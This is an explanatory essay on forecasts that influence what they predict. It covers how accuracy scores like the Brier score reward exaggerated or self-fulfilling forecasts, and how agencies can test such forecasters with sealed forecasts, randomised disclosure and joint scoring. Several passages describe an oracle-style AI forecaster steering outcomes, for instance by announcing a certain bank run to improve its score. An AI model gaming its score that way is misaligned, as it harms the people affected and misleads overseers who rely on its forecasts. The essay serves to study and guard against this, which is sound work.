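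The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both the 10% forecast and the 90% forecast. If the newspaper turned either one into a yes-or-no prediction, it would be right 90% of the time. Depositors would much prefer the 10% forecast, but if the newspaper published 90%, its record wouldn't show that 10% would have been just as accurate. Retraining wouldn't reveal this either, because a model that started above 60% would settle at 90%.

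Something similar could happen in a court. Suppose a campaign group reads a forecast before deciding how much to spend on challenging an old precedent. If the forecast gives the challenge a 10% chance, the group sends one junior lawyer, who wins 10% of the time. If the forecast is 60%, the group hires a full team, which wins 60% of the time. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the 10% forecast has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.24, because a likely defeat is easier to predict than a close contest.

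The score therefore favours the forecast that leaves the precedent in place, regardless of whether the precedent is right. Anyone who chooses which of the two forecasts to publish is helping to decide what the law will be, even though either would come true if published. Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally want a powerful AI forecaster not to think about influencing the world at all. Failing that, they would want it to choose good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones. Someone would first have to define "good", and people on opposite sides of a lawsuit will not agree on a definition.

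### Perfect calibration that explains nothing

Perdomo proved that a calibrated forecaster can still explain none of the variation in outcomes, so calibration is not as safe a standard as it might look.

His proof can be applied to a hypothetical licensing board that follows forecasts almost exactly. The board approves applications one percentage point more often than forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less often when it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster can be right on average by switching at random between 50% and a number just above it, like the forecaster who tossed a coin in the merger example.

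An auditor would find it very hard to detect a problem, because the two errors cancel out unless the auditor's test treats 50% and, say, 50.001% very differently. Checking small and large firms separately, or dividing the firms in any other way, doesn't help, because the errors also cancel within each group. Yet the forecaster gives practically the same probability for every application. Her expected Brier score is about 0.25, which equals the variance of the outcomes, so her forecasts explain none of the variation.

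Perdomo's example leaves out differences between cases. Suppose half the applicants are qualified, but the board looks only at the forecasts.

| Forecast for qualified applicants | Forecast for unqualified applicants | Expected Brier score | Qualified applicants approved | Unqualified applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | About 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
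| 0% | 100% | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

All three forecasters are calibrated to within about a percentage point. The first has made the board's decisions a matter of chance, which the auditor's test doesn't detect. Her Brier score is worse than the other two forecasters', but their scores don't show which of them gets licences to the right people and which gets them to the wrong ones.

Few real boards would follow a forecast so closely, though some Chinese courts send judges warnings that push them toward doing so. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such a setting has to influence outcomes as well as predict them accurately. He notes that the error measure can be replaced with one that rewards particular outcomes. The board would then have to say whom it wants to license before anyone could score the forecaster.

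### Scores that reward pushing the outcome

Harford quotes Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on prediction and power, as arguing that you can be certain where a person will be tomorrow only if you "make them be there". Similarly, a forecaster with influence can improve her accuracy score by making the outcome she predicted more likely.

Suppose an application has a 60% chance of approval, and the official who decides it moves that chance halfway towards whatever the forecaster says. An honest forecast of 60% leaves the chance at 60%. A forecast of 100% raises it to 80%.

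| Forecast | Chance of approval that follows | Score from uncertainty | Score from error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The forecast of 100% is 20 percentage points too high, but it gets the best score. The forecaster loses 0.04 for the error and gains 0.08 because the outcome has become easier to predict. Her accuracy on such cases also rises from 60% to 80%.

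For an application with a 40% chance of approval, the forecaster gets the best score by predicting 0%, which halves the applicant's real chance to 20%. The best-scoring forecast for an application with a 60% chance raises that chance to 80%. The gap between the two grows from 20 points to 60, although neither application has changed.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proves that if the outcome moves towards the forecast at all, an honest forecast never gets the best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule, unless the true chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. The formula above shows why. Close to the honest forecast, a small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the error part, because it is squared, but reduces the uncertainty part roughly in proportion to its size. A slight exaggeration therefore improves the expected score.

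How much the forecaster gains from this depends on how much influence they have. The next table applies Chan's solution for the Brier score to the application with a 60% chance.

| How far the chance moves towards the forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Chance of approval that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the way | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 61.3% | 60.1% |
| 25% | 65% | 61.3% |
| 40% | 80% | 68% |
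| 50% | 100% | 80% |

A leaderboard forecast might slightly influence the outcome it predicts, but the distortion is then too small to matter. As a forecast's influence increases, the distortion grows much faster than the influence does. A leaderboard test therefore can't show how a forecaster would behave with a similar scoring rule inside an agency, where its forecasts could have more influence, even if the agency's questions were no harder.

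The direction of the distortion can also change. In Chan's second model, extreme forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win don't bother to vote. The forecaster then gets the best score by understating how likely the favourite is to win. An agency that wanted to correct for the distortion would first have to know how people react to the forecasts.

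Chan also adds audits, in which the forecaster risks a penalty that grows with the gap between her forecast and the true chance. In the example with halfway influence, a moderate penalty lowers the best-scoring forecast from 100% to 70%, and a penalty ten times as large lowers it to 61%. It never reaches 60%, because small exaggerations are the hardest to catch. Chan acknowledges that audits work only if someone can find out the true chance, and that it is unclear how to penalise an AI system.

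Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with far fewer assumptions about how people react. They prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. If reactions vary smoothly and in no special pattern, the best-scoring forecast will almost never be self-consistent, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In their simulations with a version of the Brier score, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

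Their bank-run example shows how serious this could be. By their formula, a forecast that a run is certain raises the chance of one to about 95%. That forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.054, which is better than the 0.09 for each of the self-consistent forecasts of 10% and 90%. No other forecast scores as well, so an AI optimizing only for its score would announce that a run is certain.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues find that a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. They prove that this is impossible in general for three or more outcomes, which many official decisions have. The FDA, for example, can approve a drug, reject it or extend its review.

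The worry that a forecaster might manipulate outcomes to improve its score comes from research on "oracle" AI, a proposed kind of safe system that would only answer questions and never act. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions can still affect the world through its answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which proposes competition between forecasters as a remedy, traces the worry to a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. Chan and Oesterheld and colleagues rely on proofs and simulations, and nobody appears to have shown a deployed forecaster manipulating outcomes in this way.

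Whether a real system would learn to do this depends on how its developers train it. A model trained only on past cases gets no reward for influencing outcomes, because its forecasts can't change what has already happened. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that several common methods, including repeated retraining, lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or close to it. The danger is greater if developers reward a model for its score on live cases that its forecasts have affected.

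An agency could create the same incentive by choosing between suppliers. Suppose it tries two forecasting systems for a year each, on a thousand applications that all have a 60% chance of approval, and its officials' decisions shift the chance of approval halfway towards the forecast they read. One system accurately forecasts 60% every time. The other is badly overconfident and always forecasts 100%, although nobody designed it to influence anyone. The accurate system ends up with a Brier score of about 0.24 and the overconfident one about 0.20, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Because lower Brier scores are better, an agency that relied on them would buy the overconfident system.

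## How to test an AI forecaster whose forecasts are acted on

An agency that compares two forecasting systems while its officials read the forecasts can end up buying the overconfident one. It could avoid that mistake by hiding the forecasts from everyone involved. If every application has a 60% chance of approval and nobody sees a forecast, a system that always forecasts 100% gets a worse Brier score (0.40) than one that always forecasts 60% (0.24). But the agency would need a different test to learn how people behave when they see the forecasts.

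### Sealed forecasts

A *sealed forecast* is one that the forecaster records before the decision and shows to nobody who could affect that decision. An outside body can hold it, along with the date, the model version and the input documents. A sealed test avoids the main weaknesses of a backtest, because nobody has made the decision yet and so the model's training data and input can't contain traces of the outcome.

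Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto for a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the model's AUC was 0.90. The team then recorded its forecasts for new patients from August to December 2020 without showing them to the doctors, and the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The main cause was the format of the image files. When the team processed the new images in the same way as the old ones, the AUC on the same patients rose to about 0.85. A retrained model then scored above 0.90 on a later group of patients, which is better evidence because the team had not used that group to find the fault. An agency that redesigned its application form could make a forecaster fail in the same way, and a backtest on the old forms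 would not detect the failure.

A sealed test takes as long as the institution takes to decide. A London children's hospital needed six months to test forecasts of patients' length of stay on 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. A test on appeals could take years, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then. Hospitals also run silent trials in very different ways and without clear guidance, according to a review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

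Even a perfect sealed test measures only how well the system forecasts when nobody reacts to its forecasts. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as preparation for randomised trials, which can measure whether patients do better.

### Randomised disclosure

In a test of *randomised disclosure*, the forecaster makes a forecast for every case, but the tester shows it only in cases chosen at random. The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in their outcomes is an effect of showing the forecast. The Mexico City experiment used this design. If the tester also keeps the withheld forecasts, she can compare people who saw a forecast with people who had the same forecast but didn't see it.

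The number of cases needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. Suppose 50% of lawsuits settle without a forecast, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 60%. She accepts a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). The number of cases per group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

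where p₁ and p₂ are the two settlement rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen significance level and power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, this gives about 385 cases per group. Real tests usually need more.

| Situation | Difference to detect | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the shown group reads the forecast, nobody else does | 50% to 60% | 385 |
| The same, but assigned by law firm, with five cases per firm | 50% to 60% | 462 |
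| Three in ten withheld parties react as if they had seen a forecast | 53% to 60% | 784 |
| The forecast has half the effect | 50% to 55% | 1,562 |
| Only one in five parties in the shown group learns of the forecast | 50% to 52% | about 9,800 |

The second row deals with lawyers who handle several cases. A lawyer who sees forecasts for some clients will apply what she learns to the others, so the tester should assign whole firms to one group or the other. Cases from the same firm tend to turn out alike, so each one adds less information. The test therefore needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many cases, where m is the number of cases per firm and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With five cases per firm and a correlation of 0.05, it needs 1.2 times as many.

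The last row matters because lawyers may not pass a forecast on, as apparently happened in Mexico City. A test could then find no effect even though the forecast strongly affects the few people who hear it.

Withholding forecasts from some parties makes the effect look too small if those parties learn from the others, and can make it look too large if the two groups compete. Suppose an agency has 100 licences for 200 applicants and shows forecasts to half of them. Those who see the forecasts improve their applications and win 60 licences, leaving 40 for the rest. The measured effect is 20 percentage points, but showing everyone the forecasts would not increase the number of licences. The tester can avoid this problem by randomising whole regions that have separate quotas, though she will rarely have many regions to work with.

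Showing or withholding a forecast also doesn't reveal how people would react to a different number. To learn that, the tester would ideally assign the numbers at random, which would produce the kind of data Kim and Perdomo assume for their learning method. But a public agency can hardly tell an applicant with good prospects that she will probably fail. Rounding is a more honest way to get similar information. If an agency publishes forecasts only to the nearest ten points, applicants at 54.9% and 55.1% are practically identical but see 50% and 60%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that researchers can sometimes recover a prediction's effect when predictions take only a few separate values, provided someone recorded what each person saw.

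### Keeping some cases without a forecast

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) argues for continuing to withhold forecasts from a small random group even after a test has shown that they help. Its main example is a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so fewer of those women fall ill. A model retrained on their records would underestimate the danger of their risk factors, and doctors who trusted it would stop prescribing the aspirin.

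A model retrained on the withheld group doesn't have this problem. Women in that group still get ordinary care, but without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that this looks ethically doubtful, but reply that the alternatives are often worse, because an outdated or wrongly updated score harms everyone who gets one. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm from their method grows no faster than the population to the power of two-thirds, so eight times as many patients would mean at most about four times the harm.

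The argument for using a withheld group is stronger for a large agency than for a small court. A court with 60 cases a year would need years to collect a useful group, and by then its judges might have changed.

### Forecasts for each possible action

Randomised disclosure measures the effect of publishing a forecast, but an applicant deciding whether to repair her application needs to know her chance of rejection with and without the repairs. In the first section's example, the rejection rate was 60% minus 0.4 times the published forecast. The rate would follow that formula if repairs cut an application's chance of rejection from 60% to 20%, and if the share of applicants who made them equalled the forecast. An agency could then publish two conditional forecasts, 60% without repairs and 20% with them, and both would stay correct however many applicants made repairs.

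In their first theorem, which concerns a diagram of what influences what, Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast has no connection with the outcome once the action is known. This condition fails if officials also read the forecast, because it can then affect their decision regardless of whether the applicant makes repairs.

It can also fail if a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose a pessimistic forecast leads only the most careful companies to repair their applications, while a milder one leads careless companies to do so too. Repaired applications will then do better after the pessimistic forecast, but only because more careful companies made them. In practice this may be the hardest condition to meet, because an agency rarely knows why some applicants act on advice.

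Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of retraining is enough to reach a stable forecast if the condition holds, people take every action at least sometimes, the model is suitable and there is sufficient data.

Scoring these forecasts is harder because nobody observes what would have happened under the action not taken. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm, and its figures can also be applied to an agency dealing with failing care homes. Suppose 50% of homes pass their next inspection after a training course and 25% pass after a formal warning. The agency picks whichever action has the better forecast. An honest forecaster leads it to choose the course and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If she claims that 20% would pass after the course, the agency issues warnings, and her accurate forecast of 25% gets an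 expected score of 0.19. Her false forecast for the course is never scored, because no home takes it.

Boeken and colleagues' second theorem is more general. If a forecaster can influence the action at all, no ordinary scoring rule always rewards correct forecasts, even for the action that people take. They offer two remedies.

One approach is to reward the forecaster mainly for results and add a small bonus for accuracy. In the care home example, she might get one point for each home that passes and a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). She would then average 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 points per home if she is honest, and 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 if she makes the false claim. The bonus must be smaller than the gap between the actions' results, or she could score more by recommending the worse action. The agency therefore has to know roughly how large the gap is. It also has to put a number on what it wants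 and always choose the action that looks best. That is feasible for inspections, but a court can't reward a forecaster according to how many appellants win.

The other remedy is to remove the part of the Brier score that reflects how uncertain the outcome is, and charge the forecaster only for her error. For a group of n similar cases with the same forecast f and an observed approval rate of p, the estimated error is

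(p − f)² − p(1 − p)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in p. With this correction, the honest system wins the contest between the two suppliers, because its expected error is 0 and the overconfident system's is 0.04. But like calibration, this score can't show whether a system can distinguish strong applications from weak ones, so the agency still needs the sealed test.

### Why decision markets need some random choices

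In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which people bet on what would happen under each possible action. The decision-maker looks at the odds and picks an action, and bets on the other actions are void. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees with the market about wind but knows that solar's real chance is only one third.

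The market pays a forecaster for improving its forecasts, but only for the investment the company chooses. Suppose she knows that wind is the better investment and that the market's solar forecast is wrong. If she reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because her correction to the solar forecast is void. If she corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the market pays her for the correction.

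Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honest forecasts about every action only if each action has some chance of being chosen. The market must also divide each score by the probability that the chosen action had of being chosen. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect any question she never marks. If she might mark any of them, and gives more weight to those she is less likely to mark, students have reason to prepare for them all.

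Suppose the care home agency chooses the better-looking action 95% of the time and the other 5%. It multiplies the score for the rare action by 20, so each action contributes its full Brier score on average. Honest forecasts give an expected total of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. If the forecaster instead claims that 20% would pass after the course, the expected total rises to 0.53, which is worse, whichever action the agency then favours. But under this test, 50 in every 1,000 homes get a warning when a course would have worked better, and about 12 more of them fail as a result. The scores also become very noisy, because a few cases count 20 times.

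Many institutions can't make decisions at random. A court can't reverse one judgment in twenty at random, and a drug agency can't approve a medicine it believes is dangerous. Even where the law allows random choices, the forecaster has to expect the agency to make them. A probability of one in a million satisfies the theorem but would have little effect on a forecaster that expects to make a few thousand forecasts.

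The agency can instead ask a single expert for a recommendation and pay her by results, which Chen and colleagues show can work without random choices. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking for forecasts of a proxy and using them to choose the action, which works only as well as the proxy does. The agency can also randomise something less serious than its decision, such as an offer of free help.

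### Scoring forecasters against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson proposes a way to get honest conditional forecasts without the agency having to choose actions at random. The agency asks at least two forecasters and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. If one forecaster steers the agency towards an action whose result is easy to predict, everyone's score improves equally, so that forecaster gains nothing.

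Suppose two systems advise the care home agency, which believes the more favourable forecast for each action. System A falsely claims that 20% would pass after the course, while system B gives the true figure of 50%. The agency believes B and chooses the course. A's expected Brier score is 0.34 and B's is 0.25, so A loses 0.09 points to B. If both had made the false claim, either could have gained by telling the truth.

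Hudson proves that with this method the agency always takes the action it would have preferred had it known the truth. With two forecasters, it can use the average of their forecasts instead of the more favourable one. He also proves that no other kind of scoring rule achieves this if it treats all forecasters and outcomes alike, so an agency is unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

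Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained on their own scores alone became more accurate about the actions the simulated decision-maker chose but less accurate overall, because they learned to steer it towards predictable choices. Models trained with joint scores became more accurate on both measures, and the decision-maker did better. Joint scoring also removed most of the steering from models that had already learned it. Hudson had deliberately let the models learn from their influence, and a small neural network generated the outcomes, so the simulation is more a check on the mathematics than evidence about real agencies.

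The proofs assume all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Two commercial systems may use different documents, or they may be built on the same language model and make the same mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, both would get a joint score of zero, however bad their forecasts were. An agency that pays by joint scores should therefore still publish ordinary scores.

### Measuring a forecaster's power

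How much any of this matters depends on how far the forecaster can move outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *performative power*. For licence applications, it could be written as

P = max over g of the average of |y_g(u) − y(u)|,

where y(u) is applicant u's chance of approval now and y_g(u) is her chance if the forecaster switched to another method g. The maximum is over all the methods available to the forecaster.

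The absolute value matters because opposite effects can cancel out. The exaggerated forecasts in the previous section raised stronger applicants' chances by 20 points and lowered weaker applicants' chances by 20. If there are equal numbers of both, the average approval rate doesn't change, so simply comparing the shown and withheld groups would reveal no effect. Comparing the groups separately for high and low forecasts would reveal both effects.

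Nobody can test every method a forecaster might use, but the effect of any one of them gives a minimum for P. *Performative Power* (2022) illustrates this with search advertising. An earlier study found that moving an advert from second position to first added 0.0048 clicks per showing to a second-place rate of about 0.023. The search company can therefore change clicks by at least 21% by swapping two adverts. Extending this from one user to all users assumes that they don't influence each other, which is reasonable for adverts but less so for lawyers who share advice.

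A forecaster's overall effect depends as much on how many people use it as on how persuasive it is. If a company's forecasts shift its clients' chances of success by ten percentage points and 40% of applicants are clients, the average applicant's chance shifts by four points, assuming the other applicants are unaffected. An agency could use such a figure to decide how much testing a forecaster needs.

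### Testing again after a rule change

A forecaster's accuracy can fall because people are reacting to its forecasts or because the agency has changed its rules. Keeping a permanent group of cases in which the forecasts are withheld helps to distinguish these causes. If the forecasts are still accurate in that group but not in the other cases, people are probably reacting to them. If they are equally wrong in both, the cause is more likely to be new rules, new officials or a different mix of applicants.

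The number of withheld cases determines how quickly the test can detect a change in the approval rate. With 150 cases a quarter and an approval rate of 60%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. A collapse like the one in the patent office's institution rate in 2025 would be obvious within a quarter, but a drift of three or four points could go unnoticed for a year or more.

The effect of showing the forecasts also needs to be retested. A repair that used to win approval may be useless under new criteria. Applicants may also ignore a new system until it has a good record, so a test in its first months could understate its later influence.

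### A test plan for a licensing agency

Suppose an agency licenses home-care companies. It receives 500 draft applications a month, and 60% of the companies eventually get a licence. An AI system forecasts each company's chance of approval if it files the draft unchanged, and its chance if it first adds an independent safety audit. Applicants are allowed to see the forecasts, but the officials who decide on the applications are not, because officials who defer to a forecast can make almost any forecast come true.

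| Stage | Who sees forecasts | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 6 months, 3,000 drafts | Measure forecasting skill |
| 2 | Half the applicants | 8 months, 4,000 drafts | Measure the effect of disclosure |
| 3 | Nine in ten applicants | Permanent | Detect changes |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a similar order for testing models that help choose heart drugs. Developers would test a model on old records, then on new patients without showing doctors its output, then with a few doctors, and then in a randomised trial, followed by permanent monitoring.

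The agency should start its log at the draft stage, because a log of filed applications would leave out every company that a forecast had discouraged from applying. For each draft, it should record the text, both forecasts, the versions of the model and of the licensing rules, and whether the company opened the forecast. Later, it should add what the company did, who decided the application and why, and how the company performed at its first inspection, which helps to separate real improvements from cosmetic ones.

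In stage 2, the agency assigns forecasts by adviser because many companies share advisers. Suppose that without forecasts, half of all drafts lead to a licence and a successful first inspection. To detect a rise to 55%, the agency needs 1,562 drafts per group, or about 1,875 after allowing for five drafts per adviser. Collecting all 3,750 drafts takes seven and a half months, and the inspection results will arrive later. In stage 3, the agency withholds forecasts from a random tenth of applicants, or 150 a quarter.

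The agency can test the forecasts about audits by paying for some audits and choosing the recipients by lottery. Suppose 80% of the companies that win the lottery get an audit, compared with 20% of the others, and 66% of the winners get a licence, compared with 57%. Winning raises the audit rate by 60 points and the licence rate by nine, so an audit raises the chance of getting a licence by about 9/0.6 = 15 points for companies that got one because of the offer. This assumes that winning affects a company's chances only through the audit. If the system had forecast a 25-point increase for these companies, its estimate probably included the effect of other differences between companies that used to pay for an audit and those that didn't.

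**Which scores to report.** No single number covers everything the agency needs to know.

| Score | Cases used | Problem it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score compared with the base rate's 0.24 | Withheld | The system can't tell strong drafts from weak ones |
| Forecast minus actual approval rate, by forecast band | Withheld and shown, separately | Forecasts are out of date, or people's reactions make them wrong |
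| Licences with a successful first inspection, per 100 drafts | Shown compared with withheld | Disclosure does no good, or does harm |
| The same comparison for low and high forecasts | Shown compared with withheld | Forecasts push applicants further apart |
| Promised gain from an audit minus measured gain | Audit lottery | The advice is wrong |

The comparison is especially important for low forecasts, because they can lead companies to give up. Suppose 30 of every 100 companies with a forecast below 40% get a licence when they don't see the forecast. When they do see it, half give up and only 18 get a licence. The forecasts may be perfectly calibrated, but showing them leaves the public with 12 fewer licensed care companies. If the 30 companies that got a licence without seeing their forecast do as well at inspection as other companies, the agency should stop showing low forecasts on their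 own and show what would improve the application instead.

**When to suspend use.** The agency should stop showing forecasts if the average forecast in the withheld group differs from the actual approval rate by more than eight percentage points in any quarter. A perfectly calibrated system would fail that test by chance about once in five years, which is acceptable because applicants would only return to the ordinary procedure for a while. The agency should also stop if companies that saw forecasts win more licences but fail clearly more inspections than companies that didn't, since that suggests they are learning to write better applications without providing better care.

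If the agency changes its criteria or the supplier replaces the model, the forecasts should go back under seal for all applications without waiting for a new accuracy score. With all 500 monthly applications in the withheld group, the margin of error falls to about four points once the agency has decided one month's worth. If officials turn out to have been reading the forecasts, the agency has to discard the accuracy scores from that period, because they may partly reflect officials deferring to the forecasts.

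The agency should write down these limits before stage 1, when nobody yet has a successful launch to defend. The plan should also name a person who can switch the forecasts off and who works for neither the supplier nor the team that bought the system. Hospitals offer few examples to follow. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership and for rules on retiring AI systems, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire them.
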